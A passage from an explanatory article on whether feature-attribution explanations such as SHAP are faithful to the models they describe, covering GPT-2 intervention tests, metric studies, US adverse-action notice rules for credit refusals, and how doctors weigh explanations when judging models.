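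These tests don't require a planted mechanism, but they assume that the altered inputs are realistic. They also change one feature at a time, so they can miss redundant features. For example, an explanation of the OR model that gives the job no credit would satisfy the fourth relation, because changing the job alone leaves the score at 1.

### The right size but the wrong direction

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the effects of changing a network's internal signals. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They trained a linear probe to tell from GPT-2 small's features whether a film-review sentence was positive, and averaged each feature's SHAP value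 over 2,000 sentences. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

They calculated two rank correlations:

importance = correlation between |attribution| and |effect|

direction = correlation between attribution and effect

| Explanation | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP values | 0.256 | −0.054 |
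| The probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave some indication of how much a feature mattered, but not of whether it raised or lowered the model's output. Scores for importance and direction can differ because importance ignores signs. If three features have effects of +3, −2 and +1, attributions of −3, +2 and −1 get a perfect importance score of 1 and the worst possible direction score of −1. Anyone using those attributions to make the model's output more positive would strengthen the wrong features.

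For a linear probe, there is a simple formula that helps to explain the result:

average SHAP value = weight × (average activity in the explained sentences − average activity in the background sentences)

Both sets are random samples of similar sentences, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and could have either sign. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the explained sentences and 0.53 in the background, its average SHAP value is −0.06, even though activating it raises the probe's positive score. The size of the difference is still likely to be larger for features whose activity varies more, which may be why importance did better than direction.

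Averaging seems to be part of the problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed also looked at one sentence at a time, including only active features. The mean direction score was 0.144 for each sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 for the averaged values.

Their edits to the text are more directly relevant to omissions. When they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions.

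This kind of test can show that an explanation ranks an influential feature low or gives it the wrong sign. But here SHAP explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the probe and GPT-2. The correlations are also fragile, since in ten repeats with random sets of 20 features, no result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

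Agreement among explanation methods is no substitute for an intervention. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used a small neural network as the probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none had an importance score above 0.28. A definition of faithfulness can also cover the importance of a feature but not the direction of its effect. Adebayo's *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, for example, defines a faithful explanation as one whose scores indicate the size of the change when a feature is ablated.

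### Testing the criteria

A criterion that can't be used to identify a bad explanation can't be used to find an omission either. Tomsett and colleagues used several criteria to score four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. They measured how consistently each criterion ranked the methods from one photograph to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. When they started by removing the pixels rated least important, the edge detector scored best, even though its output doesn't depend on the network.

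Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid criterion must be reliable, but low agreement across photographs doesn't prove that a criterion is faulty. If SHAP is more faithful for some photographs and gradients for others, a perfect criterion would also rank the two methods differently from one photograph to the next. The edge detector's success is stronger evidence of a fault. They tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

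Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often a criterion prefers the better of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P(criterion prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

One test compared attributions from methods such as LIME or integrated gradients with attributions that gave each word a random number. On the language model BERT, comprehensiveness gave the real attribution the better score 77% of the time, and sufficiency 74%. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports much lower rates for normalised versions of these criteria, 39% and 35%, so a good result for one version doesn't carry over to others.

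Chan and colleagues have to assume that the real attributions are more faithful than the random ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this assumption by editing models to give them known reasons for their answers. This also lets them test criteria for explanations in words. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first.

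They tested seven criteria on four such tasks with two models, and none was significantly better than chance throughout. The most reliable criterion, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is paraphrased, beat chance in five of eight measurements. However, a check suggested that many of the edits had failed in one task, so problems with the planted reasons may explain some of the poor scores.

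Both studies compare a better explanation with a random or false one. Detecting an omission requires a finer distinction, between a complete explanation and one that is true but incomplete. In the lending models, comprehensiveness couldn't make that distinction under AND, and sufficiency couldn't make it under OR. A criterion could therefore score better explanations above random ones every time and still fail to detect the omission of a fact the applicant needed.

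## Which criterion fits a given use of an explanation?

A loan applicant, a medical researcher and a doctor might each need something different from a list of important features. An omission that harms one of them may not matter to the others, so the choice of criterion has to start from how the explanation will be used.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Since 1976, US lenders have had to tell applicants they refuse the principal reasons for the decision, usually in an adverse action notice. Lawmakers wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their records or correct errors.

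In *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the rules to mean that a lender using a credit-scoring system may give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These requirements rule out false reasons and some omissions.

A lender can lawfully leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't define "principal" reasons, and it accepts various methods of choosing them.

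In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from July 21. The amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because it disadvantaged a protected group. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn the amendments, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second one, filed in Massachusetts on October 29. The duty to give reasons shouldn't depend on either case, because the amendments didn't change the section on notices, according to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

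The CFPB had also issued guidance stating that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance and dozens of other documents in 2025, but didn't dispute their content in the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Shanklin and colleagues point out that the underlying legal requirements are still in force.

### Reporting the largest contributions

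Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe the Wells Fargo procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The procedure reports the largest Shapley contributions to the gap between a refused applicant and an approved one. They measure this gap in log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability of default.

Nair and colleagues treat strongly correlated features as one group to avoid running the model on combinations of values unlike any real applicant's. Grouping also gives the applicant fewer and clearer reasons.

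They tried the procedure on simulated credit-card data with ten features, combined into five groups. The lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, and the reference applicant had 1.6%. The age of the applicant's credit history contributed 1.93 to the gap in log-odds and recent credit inquiries contributed 1.17, so these were the two reasons.

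But the applicant missed the threshold by only 0.22, while the gap to the reference was 3.24. So about 93% of the gap that the procedure explained was the difference between a bare pass and an excellent application. The inquiries ranked second but contributed about five times the shortfall, so having no recent inquiries would probably have been enough for approval.

Grouping features also hides detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group of features about revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation (the share of available credit in use), a high balance or a low credit limit. A lender also can't calculate a group's contribution by adding up its members' contributions. For another applicant in the Wells Fargo example, two measures of debt contributed 0.03 and −0.20 separately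 but −0.33 as a group.

### Which choices does the law support?

Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure: the reference applicant and how Shapley values treat interactions. They find good support for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's example methods compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, although its worked example uses a much stronger applicant.

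They find that how to treat interactions remains an open question. Dividing a joint effect between two factors avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but the law doesn't require that reading. If a notice is supposed to help people find errors and improve their applications, it might be better to name the factors whose correction would help most.

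For example, a lender might give each applicant a risk score and refuse anyone who scores above 8. Missed payments add 6 points. A high card balance and a short credit history together add 10 points, but either one alone adds none. An applicant with all three problems scores 16, and the reference applicant, who has none of them, scores 0.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Score if only this factor is corrected | Decision |
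|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 6 | 10 | Refused |
| High card balance | 5 | 6 | Approved |
| Short credit history | 5 | 6 | Approved |

A notice with one reason would name missed payments, the only factor whose correction alone would not win approval. If the card balance had been recorded incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example in which a notice with two reasons omits the two factors whose correction would help most.

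A reference closer to the threshold helps here. If the reference is an approved applicant whose only problem is missed payments and who scores 6, the contributions are 0, 5 and 5, and the notice would list the balance and the credit history. The applicant still wouldn't know that correcting either one is enough.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to raise the score. Suppose the 10 points apply if the applicant has either a high balance or a short history. With the original reference, the Shapley contributions are again 6, 5 and 5, but correcting the balance or the history alone leaves the score at 16. Both factors would look irrelevant, even though correcting them together would lower the score to 6. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues don't offer single corrections as a replacement rule.

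The lender could name all three factors, which would probably satisfy the law. But the notice would be the same under both scoring rules, so applicants couldn't tell from it whether correcting one factor is enough. A lender that wants to tell them should run the model on the application with each factor corrected alone, then in combination, and check which versions pass.

A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 handles errors differently. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant could then find a wrong card balance even if the notice didn't mention it.

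### Explanations as evidence about the world

Researchers often explain a model because they want to learn about the disease, market or physical process it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify claims about how the phenomenon works. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness shows whether the way the model reaches its predictions matches the process that produces the outcomes.

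Explanations of neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the markers that show which side of the body is which. Highlighting the markers was faithful, because swapping them between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

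Testing at more hospitals won't always expose such a problem. Suppose every hospital where researchers can collect images positions sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that uses positioning and a model that uses signs of disease would then make the same predictions on every available test. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients, but researchers would have to edit an image to create that case, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that they can't get from the model.

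Even a model that is right about every possible input could use a different mechanism from the real one, just as two different sorting algorithms can return the same list. Oh and Jin also consider building known causes into the model's structure, but they argue that finding those causes in the explanation is then not a discovery, because the researcher supplied them. They conclude that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if outside theory or evidence supports taking it seriously.

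This seems right for claims about causes and mechanisms. Oh and Jin accept that a record of accuracy can be enough for predictions. A more faithful explanation wouldn't help a researcher who wants a mechanism, because the missing information isn't in the model.

Many researchers treat explanations as findings about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. These papers typically claimed that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another feature.

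To test such claims, they simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, so they knew each feature's true marginal effect (how much the outcome changes when the feature increases by one unit). They then trained black-box models on the data and compared the explanations with the true effects in three ways:

- whether each attribution had the right sign
- whether the attributions ranked the features in the right order
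- whether they identified the most important features

SHAP and LIME typically failed to match the true effects, even when the model predicted well and the features were independent. The match got worse as the number of features increased.

SHAP is mismatched partly because a SHAP value's sign depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. If the model has learned that the outcome is 2x, and x averages 5, the SHAP value at x = 3 is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, even though raising x raises the outcome.

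Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives −4/−2 = 2, the true effect. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction and averaging explanations from several accurate models each improved the match, but neither fully solved the problem. Like Oh and Jin, they recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those separately. A linear simulation is an easy case, so there is little reason to expect better results on messier data.

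### Deciding whether to trust a model

A doctor who decides whether to use a model needs to know whether it relies on sensible evidence. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied how 22 computer science students and 22 doctors made such decisions. Each person judged models for three tasks:

- telling male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only to the students
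- telling monarch from viceroy butterflies, which they taught to everyone
- telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which they taught to nobody because the doctors already knew how

For each task, participants saw four images with highlighted regions that supposedly explained a model's prediction. The regions either agreed or disagreed with expert knowledge. Each explanation also had a faithfulness score, described as the share of nearby inputs on which the explanation and the model gave the same or similar outputs. The score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The models were imaginary, and participants were told that all were 97% accurate. They rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

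The table shows the average change in rating for the two tasks that had both experts and lay people.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors as experts (X-rays) | Students as experts (butterfly sex) | Students as lay people (X-rays) | Doctors as lay people (butterfly sex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with expert knowledge, high faithfulness | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Agrees with expert knowledge, low faithfulness | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
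| High faithfulness, agrees with expert knowledge | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| High faithfulness, disagrees with expert knowledge | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Experts gave much better ratings when the explanation agreed with what they knew, and all four differences were statistically significant. The students behaved like the doctors once they had learned the task, so the effect seems to come from expertise rather than medical training in particular. One doctor wrote that the highlighted regions were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

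The researchers also concluded that lay people base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is weaker, since only one of the four differences (0.80) was significant. The experts' difference of 0.82 wasn't significant, but the study had too few participants to show that experts ignored faithfulness.

When faithfulness is high, experts are right to care whether an explanation agrees with their knowledge, because there is reason to distrust a model that relies on the wrong part of a lung. But they were wrong to let the highlighted regions sway them when the faithfulness score was 0.05, since those regions showed almost nothing about the model. The lay people's supposed rule is also unsound, because a faithful explanation can describe a bad model.

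A hospital could therefore test explanations first and withhold any that fail. This study can't show whether that would improve decisions, because it measured ratings of imaginary models.

### What to report with an explanation

Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a faithfulness evaluation state and justify the choices behind it. Readers also need to know what the explanation is meant to show and what it is known to leave out. The table gives examples of such reporting for the invented loan applicant (under the first scoring rule) and the X-ray markers.

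| What to state | Refused applicant | X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Correcting the card balance alone would win approval | The network's output depends on the side marker |
| Comparisons | The same application with each factor corrected, alone and in combination | The same image with the marker swapped, and with a random patch of equal size swapped |
| Baseline | An approved applicant's value for each corrected factor | The marker or patch from an image with the opposite diagnosis |
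| Known omissions | How far the balance would have to fall | Whether the marker has anything to do with the disease, and what else the network uses |

If the lender had tested only single corrections, it should also list the effects of combined corrections as unknown.
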